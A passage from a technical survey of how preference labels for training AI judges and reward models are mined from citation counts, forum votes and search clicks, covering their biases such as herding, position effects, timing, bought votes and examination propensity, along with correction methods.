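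Two other studies give reasons to distrust judgments of untested ideas. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) compared 100 ideas from a system that searched the literature with 100 from the same language model without search. A different language model rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Jiang then looked for similar papers published over the following 30 months and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its best match. The search-based ideas scored 2.5 times as high as the others. Among the search-based ideas, those rated higher for expected impact tended to score slightly lower (a correlation of −0.22). The study is small, and a good idea that nobody pursued scores zero.

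In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by human experts and some by a language model. Review scores then fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many measures. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the Scientific Thinker ideas in their study this way.

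*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) nevertheless uses the 30B version of the judge to grade research proposals from AI models. The grade is based on how often the judge predicts more citations for these proposals than for reconstructed National Science Foundation proposals.

### From citations to merit

Many citations are not recommendations. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 references in their own papers. The respondents said that 54% of the references had little or no influence on their research choices. A paper's citation total is more informative than a single citation, though. A reference with one citation had a 6.2% chance of being a major influence, compared with 20.6% for a reference with 10,000.

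Influence is also only part of a paper's merit. According to *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022), citations best reflect a paper's impact on science and may undervalue rigour, originality and benefit to society; prizes also reward partly different things from citations. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) reports that the value of citation counts varies greatly between fields, and that they are useless in some arts and humanities fields. *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications* (2016) asked scholars to compare papers and found that total citations did not reliably indicate how much a paper had mattered to their own work.

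A paper's fame can affect how often it is cited. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed randomly chosen respondents a paper's citation count. Seeing the count lowered their opinion of papers in the less-cited half of the field. An early lead in citations can therefore widen by itself, and pairing papers of the same age doesn't prevent this. Scientific Judge isn't given authors' names, but an abstract can still reveal a famous laboratory. When it correctly picked Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper on extracting information from documents, its written reasoning mentioned "brand power".

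Tong and colleagues checked for such effects with 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, quarter and subcategory, and another 245 pairs in which the papers were similar in topic according to an embedding model. Across both sets, training raised the accuracy of the 4B and 30B judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points. Author fame and broad topic are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although consistency could again account for some of it.

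These controls apply only to the test pairs. The training pairs still include famous laboratories and popular topics, so the judge can still use those features wherever they appear.

Citation counts partly reflect how fashionable a topic is. A paper on a topic with few researchers has few people to cite it, as *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) points out. Matching papers by subcategory helps little, because a subcategory contains both crowded and quiet topics. The 245 topic-matched pairs are a better check, but they aren't matched by kind of paper. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) looked for features inside a language model that predict citations. Some of these features indicate that a paper is a survey, and others that it names a particular technology. A model like Scientific Thinker can easily imitate both traits.

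**Visibility.** ArXiv announces each day's papers in a list, roughly in order of submission. Some authors submit just after the daily deadline to appear at the top, and their papers tend to be good. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) separated these papers from those that came first by accident. In three areas of physics, the papers that came first by accident had median citation counts 38%, 44% and 71% higher than papers further down, years after the list had disappeared. *Last but not Least* (2010) also found a citation boost for papers near the end of the list.

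A 44% boost from a paper's position in the day's list turns 25 citations into 36, a large enough gap to make two equally good papers a training pair. Matching papers by field and time can't remove this effect, since both may come from the same day's list. For Scientific Judge, however, the effect is close to random noise, because a paper's title and abstract don't show its position in the list.

**Delayed recognition.** Tong and colleagues gathered their papers in December 2025, so those from late 2024 had only about a year to collect citations. The test on 2025 papers used citation counts from July 2026, when some of the papers were seven months old. Matching gives both papers the same amount of time, but it can't correct the label of a paper whose importance becomes clear a decade later. Training only on older papers would reduce the problem but would teach the model older fashions.

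**Critical citations.** A citation that disputes a paper raises its citation count as much as one that builds on it. The matching and controls don't account for why a paper is cited, so removing critical citations would require reading the passages that contain them. If bold claims attract rebuttals, a judge could learn to favour bold claims.

**Citation rings.** Some authors trade or buy citations. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) documents "citation mills" that sell them, and explains that the pattern of links between papers can't show with certainty which citations were bought. The conditions for a training pair offer little protection against this, and the controls don't address it. For example, ten bought citations would put an otherwise uncited paper above one with two genuine citations.

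Language models' preferences may also bias future citation counts. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave language models the same panels of papers and a limited number of citations to assign. Models from different companies shared a preference for certain papers that human experts given the same panels did not show. A paper's text was enough to predict the preference, and more than half of the excess concentration of citations remained when several models were mixed. If researchers let AI models choose their references, a judge trained on the resulting counts could learn the models' citation preferences.

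### Comparing the judge with researchers

A gold set for research ideas would consist of scientists' own preferences. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built one in *TASTE* from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, keeping only preferences that researchers held strongly after discussing them with a colleague. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best language model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and most models were close to chance. These are general-purpose models and the margin of error is about ten points, but the result suggests that a model can predict citations well and still choose poorly between proposals.

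The way an idea is presented may explain part of the difference. A LessWrong post, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, reduced 38 papers on reinforcement learning to their core ideas and asked language models to compare them. The models were poor at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest. Longer technical summaries didn't help much, but full introductions and methods sections helped more. This is weak evidence that the models rely on how authors present their work, since the test covered few papers on one narrow topic.

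*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) tests Scientific Judge more directly, by predicting which proposals seven quantum researchers would prefer. Fan and colleagues started from several different judges and adapted each one to each researcher with 15 comparisons. Starting from Scientific Judge gave a score of 0.644, where 1 means predicting every preference correctly in both orders. A general-purpose judge gave 0.583, a judge that grades proposals against written criteria gave 0.667, and the paper's own starting point gave 0.693. There were only 70 test pairs, so the gap between Scientific Judge and the criteria-based judge is less than two pairs. Two of the researchers also made opposite choices on the same proposals, so no single ranking could match both.

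## Labels from forum votes

Votes on a question-and-answer forum are closer to a real comparison than citations are, because the answers appear together and respond to the same question. To make a preference pair, a developer uses the question as the prompt, takes two of its answers, and labels the one with the higher net score (upvotes minus downvotes) as better.

Most threads yield no preference pairs, because a pair requires at least two answers with different vote totals. *WorldPM* (Wang et al.) reports that most Stack Exchange questions had only one answer and that many answers had no upvotes. The site still supplied about 15 million pairs.

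### Choosing which pairs to keep

Wang and colleagues found little benefit in requiring a lead of more than one vote, although a one-vote lead may reflect only one reader's mood. They grouped Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes and trained a model on each group. On RewardBench, a public test of preference models, the model trained on pairs one or two votes apart reached 79.9% accuracy, and the one trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart reached 85.2%. On another test, RM-Bench, the first model did better, with 75.2% against 71.1%.

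Stanford researchers suggest the opposite. Their Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums. On its cooking forum, a model did better on most held-out pairs after training only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs per post. But this experiment introduced the score threshold and the cap on pairs together, and it measured how well the model predicted Reddit votes, while Wang and colleagues used outside benchmarks. A wide margin may therefore help a model predict votes without making it a better judge of answers.

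The margin can be a difference or a ratio. Totals of 2 and 1 differ by one vote, as do 102 and 101, but the second lead is far easier to put down to chance. If readers voted independently, a rough measure of the evidence would be

(v₁ − v₂) / √(v₁ + v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the two totals. This gives 0.6 for 2 against 1, 0.07 for 102 against 101, and 5.8 for 200 against 100. Values above about 2 are hard to explain by luck. A ratio alone would treat the first and last cases as equals.

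Busy threads can also dominate the training data. A thread of fifty comments with different scores yields 1,225 possible pairs, and each comment appears in 49 of them, so a model can memorise the comments instead of learning what distinguishes them. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) sampled its training data by question, so that long threads carried no extra weight.

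On Stack Exchange, the person who asked the question can also mark one answer as accepted. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic study, combined acceptance with votes in one score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if accepted.

The Anthropic formula gives −1 to answers with a negative vote total. Because it uses a logarithm, answers with 12 and 20 upvotes both score 4 and make no pair, while acceptance is worth roughly a doubling of the votes. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues count acceptance as one extra upvote. The two rules can therefore give the same pair of answers opposite labels. If an accepted answer has 7 upvotes and its rival has 10, the accepted answer wins 4 to 3 under the Anthropic formula but loses 8 to 10 under the *WorldPM* rule.

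### Vote counts as soft labels

A simple "better" label treats a lead of 101 votes to 9 exactly like one of 15 to 14. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replace it with an estimated probability. They start from a prior belief, a Beta(c, c) distribution, which favours neither answer, and treat each vote as an independent choice between the two. The average of the updated distribution becomes the label:

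p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c).

With c = 1, totals of 101 and 9 give 0.91, 15 and 14 give 0.52, and 14 and 9 give 0.60. The training loss then includes both possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

loss = −p log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − p) log σ(r₂ − r₁).

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the gap between the scores r₁ and r₂ equals the log-odds of p, which simplifies to ln((v₁ + c) / (v₂ + c)). In the three examples, this gap is 2.32, 0.06 and 0.41. With an ordinary label, p is 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

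Rosset and colleagues get a similar effect from a margin. Their loss is

max(0, m − (r_w − r_l)), with m = log₁₀(v_w / v_l),

where w is the answer with more votes and l the other. Training stops pushing the scores apart once the gap reaches m, which is 1.05 for 101 against 9 and only 0.03 for 15 against 14.

Cho and colleagues used their soft labels in DPO, which trains a policy directly on pairs. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before preference training. With LLaMA 7B and general prompts, the model trained with ordinary DPO on SHP won only 32.7% of comparisons, so the training had made it worse. The model trained with vote-based labels won 55.4%, and one trained with a version of DPO that assumed the same 30% chance of error for every pair won 52.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from softening every label equally, and the vote counts added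 about three points. With the smaller Pythia 2.8B, vote-based labels gained about one point over ordinary DPO, which is within the margin of error.

The formula also treats each vote as a choice between the two answers, but someone who upvotes one may never have read the other, or may have upvoted both. If two answers are equally good but ten times as many people see the first, they would get something like 100 votes and 10, and the formula would give 90% confidence that the first is better.

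### Preference model pre-training

Askell and colleagues used votes in an intermediate stage called preference model pre-training, and didn't expect them to replace human judgments. A language model first learns to predict text, then trains on millions of mined pairs, and finally trains on a small set of comparisons for the target task.

Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million of their mined training pairs. Reddit supplied 1.1 million, all from forums the researchers considered good, and each pair consisted of two comment threads that differed only in the last comment. The other 1.4 million came from Wikipedia and didn't involve votes. When an editor undid a change as suspected vandalism, the restored text became the preferred version and the vandalised text the rejected one.

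The researchers tested the idea on summarisation, common-sense completion and several ethics datasets. With only 500 pairs for the final stage, the extra training substantially improved average accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, though less. Mined votes thus helped most when human labels were scarce, even though Stack Exchange threads have little in common with ethics tests.

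A change to the form of the training pairs improved results, which suggests that the models were also learning things from votes that did not transfer. Askell and colleagues turned each pair, in which A beats B, into two new ones: A tagged "good" beats A tagged "bad", and B tagged "bad" beats B tagged "good". The model then learns roughly which texts are good, without learning a full ranking. This improved accuracy on later tasks by about five points when the model trained on 500 pairs from the task, and by about two points with 5,000. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned a forum's exact ranking must partly unlearn it for a task with a different one. They tested this by training a model to rank 676 meaningless symbols in one arbitrary order, then in another. When the two orders differed enough, the model learned the second more slowly than if it had never been trained on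 the first.

The loss used in the extra training stage also matters. Training on the comparisons alone helped when there were very few human labels, but with more labels the model did worse than one that had skipped the stage. Adding ordinary next-word prediction on the preferred text solved the problem. Askell and colleagues suspect that training on comparisons alone encourages a model to rely on trivial features, such as length and the frequency of certain words.

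### WorldPM: more votes and larger models

Wang and colleagues asked whether preference models keep improving when trained on more votes. To choose a source, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The table compares the results with those of ArmoRM, an existing open preference model of similar size.

| Test | Stack Exchange | Quora | Reddit | ArmoRM |
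|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices in Chatbot Arena | 62.8% | 60.2% | 55.1% | 60.2% |
| Questions with checkable answers | 62.1% | 57.7% | 59.4% | 64.3% |
| RMB, labelled mainly by GPT-4 | 76.7% | 66.1% | 59.5% | 72.3% |
| RewardBench | 84.4% | 69.0% | 77.0% | 89.8% |
| RM-Bench | 72.5% | 60.9% | 60.7% | 75.4% |

Stack Exchange did best of the three on every test. Wang and colleagues point to stricter moderation as the reason. As evidence, they used a 72-billion-parameter preference model to remove pairs where its preference differed from the votes. Filtering raised Quora's RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%, but Stack Exchange's only from 84.4% to 84.9%. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain Stack Exchange's lead, because a model trained only on the site's mathematics board did about as well, with 62.9% on the Arena choices and 83.3% on RewardBench.

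Wang and colleagues nevertheless decided against filtering. A model trained only on the Stack Exchange pairs that the filter rejected most strongly scored 15.8% on RewardBench, so reversing all its choices would have given 84.2%. They conclude that the filter selects for a particular taste and that the rejected votes express real preferences. But taste should matter little on questions with checkable answers, and there the same model chose the right answer only 35% of the time, well below chance. Many of the rejected votes may therefore have gone to worse answers.

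For the main experiment they trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on all 15 million pairs, using each pair once. The results depended on what the tests measured:

- **Finding flaws.** These tests pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains a planted error or misses the question. The loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- **Checkable answers.** On six tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and following instructions, the smallest model improved on none. The middle one improved slightly on two and became worse on some of the harder ones. The largest improved on all six.
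- **Subjective preference.** More data brought no lasting improvement at any size, whether the judges were Arena visitors, trained experts or GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues attribute the last result partly to style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of pairs in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same while accuracy on the second rose. The model was slowly coming to depend less on length, so it would agree less often with judges who like long answers.

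In one experiment that fits this account well, preference models chose the best of 256 answers from a chatbot, and they chose shorter answers as they trained on more votes. On Arena Hard, where the AI judge is told to value concision, results improved until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where scores rise with answer length, the 72-billion-parameter model's results peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

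Style can't be the whole explanation, though. Wang and colleagues repeated the subjective tests with a correction for length and formatting:

adjusted gap = α × (gap in model scores) + β · (gaps in style),

with the weights α and β fitted to the judges' choices. After this correction, the largest model generally did better than the middle one, but neither improved with more data. The correction also made little difference to the experts' test, where progress had stalled too. Wang and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that Stack Exchange voters and the judges value different things, in which case more votes wouldn't help.

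Votes were more useful as preparation for training on other labels. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy after final training on each of three preference datasets, without and with prior *WorldPM* training. All figures are corrected for style.

| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
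| Mathematics | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Code | 60.8% → 69.3% | 67.3% → 70.2% | 72.2% → 73.5% |
| Planted factual errors | 81.0% → 82.2% | 80.2% → 79.5% | 85.7% → 84.5% |

As in the Anthropic study, the gains were usually largest where other labels were scarce. Scores on safety tests did not consistently improve. When the team used the resulting preference model as the reward for training a chatbot, *WorldPM* preparation raised the chatbot's scores on five in-house tests by 1.1 to 7.9 points.

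Training on votes alone can produce a model that misjudges AI-written answers. In a smaller experiment, Rosset and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter model on Stack Exchange votes, then tested it on pairs of AI-written answers to difficult research questions. It agreed with the majority of human judges on 38.3% of pairs, worse than guessing. Forum votes compare one person's writing with another's, and the model had learned to give low scores to ChatGPT answers that people liked. After the researchers added training pairs built by rules, many of them from AI-written answers, agreement rose to 66.8%. Held-back forum pairs wouldn't reveal this failure, so a developer who plans to score a chatbot needs to test the preference model on a chatbot's answers.

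### What votes measure besides quality

Earlier answers have more time to collect votes, and on a busy thread most readers may have left before a late answer appears. Readers can also see how others have voted. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested the effect of seeing those votes by giving randomly chosen comments on a news site an artificial upvote or downvote. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that random choice was essential, since a comment with a high score may attract more votes simply because it is good.

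The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The next person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect overall because other readers corrected them. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

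On some sites, readers don't correct planted downvotes. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) reports a similar experiment with Reddit posts, in which a single planted upvote raised scores, measured four days later, and a single planted downvote lowered them.

A 25% boost turns 20 votes into 25, which is enough to decide a pair under the basic recipe but not under a rule that requires a 30% lead. Herding also undermines the soft labels, which assume independent votes. If later voters follow earlier ones, a total of 101 may reflect far fewer separate judgments, and the formula will overstate how certain the preference is.

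An answer's position on the page also affects its votes. Until August 2009, Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, then began to shuffle them. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, used the change as a natural experiment and found that a slightly higher position could raise an answer's chance of a vote by up to 30%. They also asked paid workers to choose the best of eight answers, shown in random order with made-up scores. The top four positions received 68% of the choices, compared with the roughly half expected if only quality mattered. Showing scores made the top positions more attractive, but once they accounted for position, the scores had a negligible effect. On a site that sorts by score, an answer with an early lead can therefore keep gaining votes just by staying near the top.

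Length and acceptance also predict votes. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, analysed 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. Voters tended to choose answers that were high on the page, that made up a large share of the words in the thread, or that the asker had accepted. These features mattered more as the number of answers grew, perhaps because voters compared the answers less carefully, although late voters may also differ from early ones. The evidence on length is ambiguous, since longer answers may be better. The evidence on acceptance is stronger, because the same answer was more likely to get votes after acceptance than before. A developer who adds a bonus for acceptance to a vote-based score therefore partly counts acceptance twice.

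An answer's position on the page usually leaves no trace in its text, so it acts mostly as noise, like a paper's place in arXiv's daily list. The answer's length, however, is always available to the model.

Reddit voters may also reward answers for being entertaining. Cho and colleagues suspect this because one of their comparison models, trained on Reddit votes without soft labels, often gave engaging but unclear answers. In one thread from SHP, someone asks why shower water feels different on the head and the body. A comment suggesting that the reader google "human homunculus" has 21 votes, while one explaining how wet hair slows the change in temperature has 9, so the basic recipe labels the first as the better answer.

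How much voters reward such things depends on the forum. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) modelled votes in 45 Reddit communities and found that scholarly communities favoured long and stimulating comments, argumentative ones favoured sarcasm and directness, and support groups favoured empathy. SHP's documentation likewise warns that a model trained on one forum predicts votes poorly on an unrelated one. Stack Exchange communities, unlike Reddit communities, share one set of rules and a similar idea of a good answer, which may explain why the mathematics board succeeded in *WorldPM* despite this.

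Finally, people can buy votes or cast them from fake accounts. Aral, who helped run the 2013 experiment, warned that marketers and political operatives could profit from a false appearance of popularity. Threads with few votes are the easiest to corrupt. If two answers have five votes each, one purchased vote creates a preference pair, and three for the same answer raise its soft label from 0.50 to 0.60, even if they influence no real readers.

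### The Stanford timing rule

SHP deals with the advantage of early comments by discarding data. It includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the later one. (One line of the documentation has the order backwards, but the accompanying explanation and the time data make the rule clear.)

Suppose comment A appears as soon as a thread opens, and 1,500 people see it. Comment B appears six hours later, and 500 people see it. If 4% of A's readers and 8% of B's readers upvote, A has 60 votes and B has 40. The basic recipe labels A as better, although B's readers were twice as likely to upvote. The Stanford rule drops the pair because the earlier comment has more votes. If 15% of B's readers had upvoted, B would have had 75 votes, and the rule would have kept the pair and labeled B as better.

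In general, if votes equal the number of readers n times the approval rate q, B wins only when

q_B / q_A > n_A / n_B.

The right-hand side is 3 in this example. It is at least 1 as long as the later comment had no more readers than the earlier one, and any pair that passes the rule then has the right label, apart from luck in the voting. The rule doesn't require knowing how many people saw either comment.

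However, it also discards many correct labels. If 10% of A's readers had upvoted it, A would have been the better comment and led by 150 votes to 40, but the pair would still be discarded. The first comment in a thread can never be labeled the better one, however good it is.

The later comment is the preferred one in every SHP pair, except when both were posted in the same second, so anything in the text that suggests lateness also predicts the label. The model could learn to favor a phrase such as "I'm surprised nobody has mentioned", and a chatbot trained against the model might begin to use it. A developer could instead keep all the pairs and give the model the posting times as an extra input, as one of Li and colleagues' comparison methods does. The developer could then set the time to the same value for every answer when scoring a chatbot.

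The rule also depends on later comments having fewer readers, which isn't always true. A post may reach Reddit's front page hours after it appears, and a late comment that gets a few quick upvotes may rise above older ones just as many new readers arrive. Under the timing rule, the resulting lead in votes would count as evidence of quality.

SHP's requirement that the preferred comment be the later one doesn't correct biases unrelated to time. A later comment can still win because it is long or funny, or because someone bought votes for it. Votes are an especially weak guide to accuracy. SHP's documentation warns that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources. It also notes that Reddit users could see the scores when they voted and might have chosen differently without them. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a successor with more than a million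 examples, adds pairs from Stack Exchange, where sorting by score gives early leaders a further advantage.

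## Labels from clicks and other silent behaviour

Most readers don't vote, but a search engine collects clicks from almost everyone who uses it, because clicking is part of searching. The easiest way to turn clicks into preference pairs is to treat a clicked result as better than an unclicked one on the same page. But a missing click doesn't always mean the user rejected the result. They may have found an answer higher up and never looked that far.

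### The examination model

Search researchers usually assume that a user clicks a result if they see it and judge it relevant, and that its position on the page affects only whether they see it:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(relevant).

P(seen) is called the result's propensity. Suppose everyone sees the first result and a quarter of users see the fifth. Users click the first in 30% of searches and the fifth in 15%, so the first looks twice as good. Dividing each result's click rate by its propensity gives a relevance of 0.30 / 1.0 = 0.30 for the first and 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60 for the fifth, so the fifth ranks higher.

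The same numbers show how little a missing click reveals. Write e for the propensity and r for the relevance. If the user didn't click, the chance that they would have found the result relevant anyway is

r(1 − e) / (1 − re).

This chance is 0.45 / 0.85, or 0.53, for the fifth result, so a developer who treats its missing clicks as rejections will be wrong slightly more often than right. The chance is zero for the first result, because everyone sees it.

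*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims et al., 2016) applied this correction to training ranking models. Its method, inverse propensity weighting, multiplies the loss for each click by 1/e. If only a quarter of users see a result, it gets a quarter of the clicks it would get if everyone saw it, so counting each click four times corrects the total on average.

Weighting the clicks also adds noise. The variance of a weighted click is r(1/e − r), which is 0.21 for the first result and 2.04 for the fifth, so the fifth needs about ten times as many searches for an equally precise estimate. At a propensity of 0.01, one accidental click would count as a hundred clicks. Developers usually cap the weights, which brings back some of the bias. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) treats any propensity below 0.1 as 0.1, so no click counts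 more than ten times.

Weighting the clicks doesn't account for whether the user saw the losing, unclicked result in a pair. One remedy is Propensity Ratio Scoring, which *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) uses as a baseline. This method gives a pair more weight if the user probably saw the unclicked result, because the missing click is then better evidence of rejection.

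### Estimating what users saw

The correction depends on the propensities. If the developer in the example believed that half of users saw the fifth result, its corrected relevance would be 0.30 and the two results would tie. Some studies, such as *To Model or to Intervene* (2019), assume that the propensities are known, but a search engine has to estimate them.

The most direct way to measure how position affects clicks is to show the same result in different positions. Its relevance to the query stays the same, so any change in its click rate comes from the position. If a page draws clicks from 40% of users at the top and 10% in fifth place, the fifth position's propensity is a quarter of the first's. Joachims and colleagues collected such data by moving randomly chosen results to the top.

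Swapping search results makes the ranking worse for some users, and *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) adds that it is statistically inefficient. The paper proposes intervention harvesting, which uses swaps that have already happened. Search companies often run several ranking models at once, which put the same page in different positions for the same query.

Other methods estimate relevance and propensity together from ordinary logs. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) presents the dual learning algorithm, in which one model estimates relevance, another estimates propensity, and each supplies the weights for training the other. RegressionEM starts with rough estimates of relevance and propensity, uses the formula above to calculate the probability that each unclicked result is relevant, retrains on those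 probabilities, and repeats.

Joint estimation can fail however much data there is, because different combinations of propensity and relevance can fit the clicks equally well. Statisticians call such a model unidentified. Suppose the fifth result in the example always appears in fifth place. Its 15% click rate fits a propensity of 0.25 and a relevance of 0.60, but it also fits 0.50 and 0.30, or 1.0 and 0.15.

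Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, work out when this happens to two-tower models, which are popular in industry. One network scores the page, another scores the position, and the two scores add up:

P(click) = σ(position score + relevance score).

If each page appears in only one position, one can add any constant to a position's score and subtract it from the relevance scores of all the pages shown there. This changes no click probabilities, but it may change the order of pages from different positions. If the same page appears in two positions for the same query, those positions must have the same constant. A chain of such pairs connecting all the positions is enough, since it leaves only one constant for the whole model, and that constant doesn't affect the order. Similar pages in different positions can replace identical ones, but the result is then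 approximate.

A good search engine makes this harder, because it keeps strong pages at the top and weak ones at the bottom. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke show that this ordering does not harm an identified model that describes users' behaviour correctly. If the model describes that behaviour incorrectly, though, the ordering can amplify its errors.

A cruder method, used in *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023), skips the joint estimation and derives fixed weights from the click rate at each position. The weights rise from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth. The stated reason is that invalid clicks, attacks and differences in presentation may distort learned propensities. But raw click rates are also lower further down the page because the better results are at the top, so weights based on them can overcorrect. The developer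 can adjust the size of the weights with an extra setting, but must then choose how much bias to assume.

### The test on Baidu's search logs

Most of the evidence for these methods came from simulations in which researchers generated the clicks themselves, often from the same examination model that the methods assume. Baidu-ULTR, named after the field of unbiased learning to rank, made a realistic test possible. It contains 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu and 397,572 query-document pairs that experts rated for relevance. The dataset's creators tried four corrections: inverse propensity weighting, RegressionEM, dual learning and pairwise debiasing. Overall, none did significantly better than a model trained on the raw clicks, although dual learning helped on frequent queries.

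Hager and colleagues found serious problems with that comparison. Putting the test documents in random order gave a DCG (nDCG without the division by the best possible total) of about 6.69, higher than any of the original models, with or without correction. The creators had also taken their propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data, and about a fifth of the documents were placeholders with no useful content. The original result is weak evidence against the corrections because all the models scored below random order.

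Hager and colleagues repeated the experiment much more carefully. They removed the placeholders, estimated position bias from the logs, and trained small ranking models on about 1.8 million sessions. The table gives the scores for models that used features from the team's own language model.

| Training loss | Raw clicks | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | 7.55 | Inverse propensity 7.44, two-tower 7.64, RegressionEM 7.66 |
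| All results on the page together | 7.84 | Inverse propensity 7.89, dual learning 7.89 |
| LambdaRank, which compares pairs of results | 8.23 | Pairwise debiasing 8.22 |

The best correction added about 0.1, while a better loss function added up to 0.7. When the team trained whole language models on clicks, the corrections had larger effects, many of them harmful. The best of these models used raw clicks and scored 8.48. Dual learning lowered the score to 7.80, and inverse propensity weighting lowered it to 7.45.

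The models that used the corrections predicted clicks better, but their rankings were no closer to the experts'. BM25, the word-matching formula, scored 9.54, higher than every model trained on clicks. Some of those models had the BM25 score as an input, and the best of them still reached only 7.81.

Hager and colleagues rule out a lack of position bias as the cause, because several methods of estimating the bias all showed that it was strong. For the same reason, they think it unlikely that the model was unidentified. However, they also suspect that Baidu moved pages between positions for unrecorded reasons, which could mislead all the methods in the same way and makes their agreement less reassuring.

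Position may be only one of several biases. Mao, Zou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* that a result with a video takes up more of the screen and often gets more clicks. Their method is designed to find the page features that influence clicks, including height and media type, and remove their effects as well. They report better rankings on real search data.

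A third explanation is that unclicked results are wrongly treated as irrelevant. Most documents on Baidu's first page are relevant, including most of those nobody clicked, and correcting the weights of the clicks leaves these false negatives in place. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *CIR at the NTCIR-17 ULTRE-2 Task*, consider this a much worse problem than position bias. They trained a model on ordinary click logs with dual learning, used its scores as new labels for the unclicked results, and trained again. This raised nDCG slightly, from 0.525 to 0.536, about the same as a decision-tree model trained directly on expert ratings.

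The best explanation for BM25's success is that the training and test documents differ. The click logs contain only the top ten results, while the experts also rated documents ranked as low as thousandth. A model trained on the logs therefore learns to choose among good pages but learns little about rejecting bad ones. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. Adding irrelevant documents to the training data made click-trained models better at rejecting irrelevant documents and at ordering the relevant ones.

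Finally, the experts and the users may have wanted different things. A user may click a page because it suits what they were doing a minute earlier, which an expert who sees only the query can't know. If so, the expert ratings are an imperfect gold set, and some of the apparent failure isn't real.

Newer methods have improved on these scores. *RewardRank* (2025) trains on whether a whole page of results draws any click. It reports 8.42, against 8.23 for LambdaRank, but its score is still well below BM25's.

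Yu, Bi and colleagues also tested whether a language model's labels could replace clicks. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, to label about 2.6 million pairs of queries and documents. This took less than eight hours on eight graphics processors when the model read a whole page of results at once. Ranking models trained on its labels did better than those trained on clicks for rare and moderately common queries, but worse for frequent queries, where many pages match the words and users choose partly by authority and quality. The best results came from training on both and giving clicks more influence on frequent queries. Clicks thus seem to contain information about quality that a language model can't easily get from the text.

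### Copies, skips and ImplicitRM

A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, so there is no need to correct for an answer's position in a list. Users can press a thumbs-up or a heart, but few do. For most answers, the only recorded behaviour is something like copying the text, sharing it, following a link or moving on. How likely users are to do any of these depends heavily on the kind of conversation. Someone who asks for a fact to put in a report may copy a good answer, while someone chatting about their day almost never will.

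Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for training a preference model on such data. They assume that a user copies an answer only if the answer is good and the user is inclined to act:

copied = good × inclined to act,

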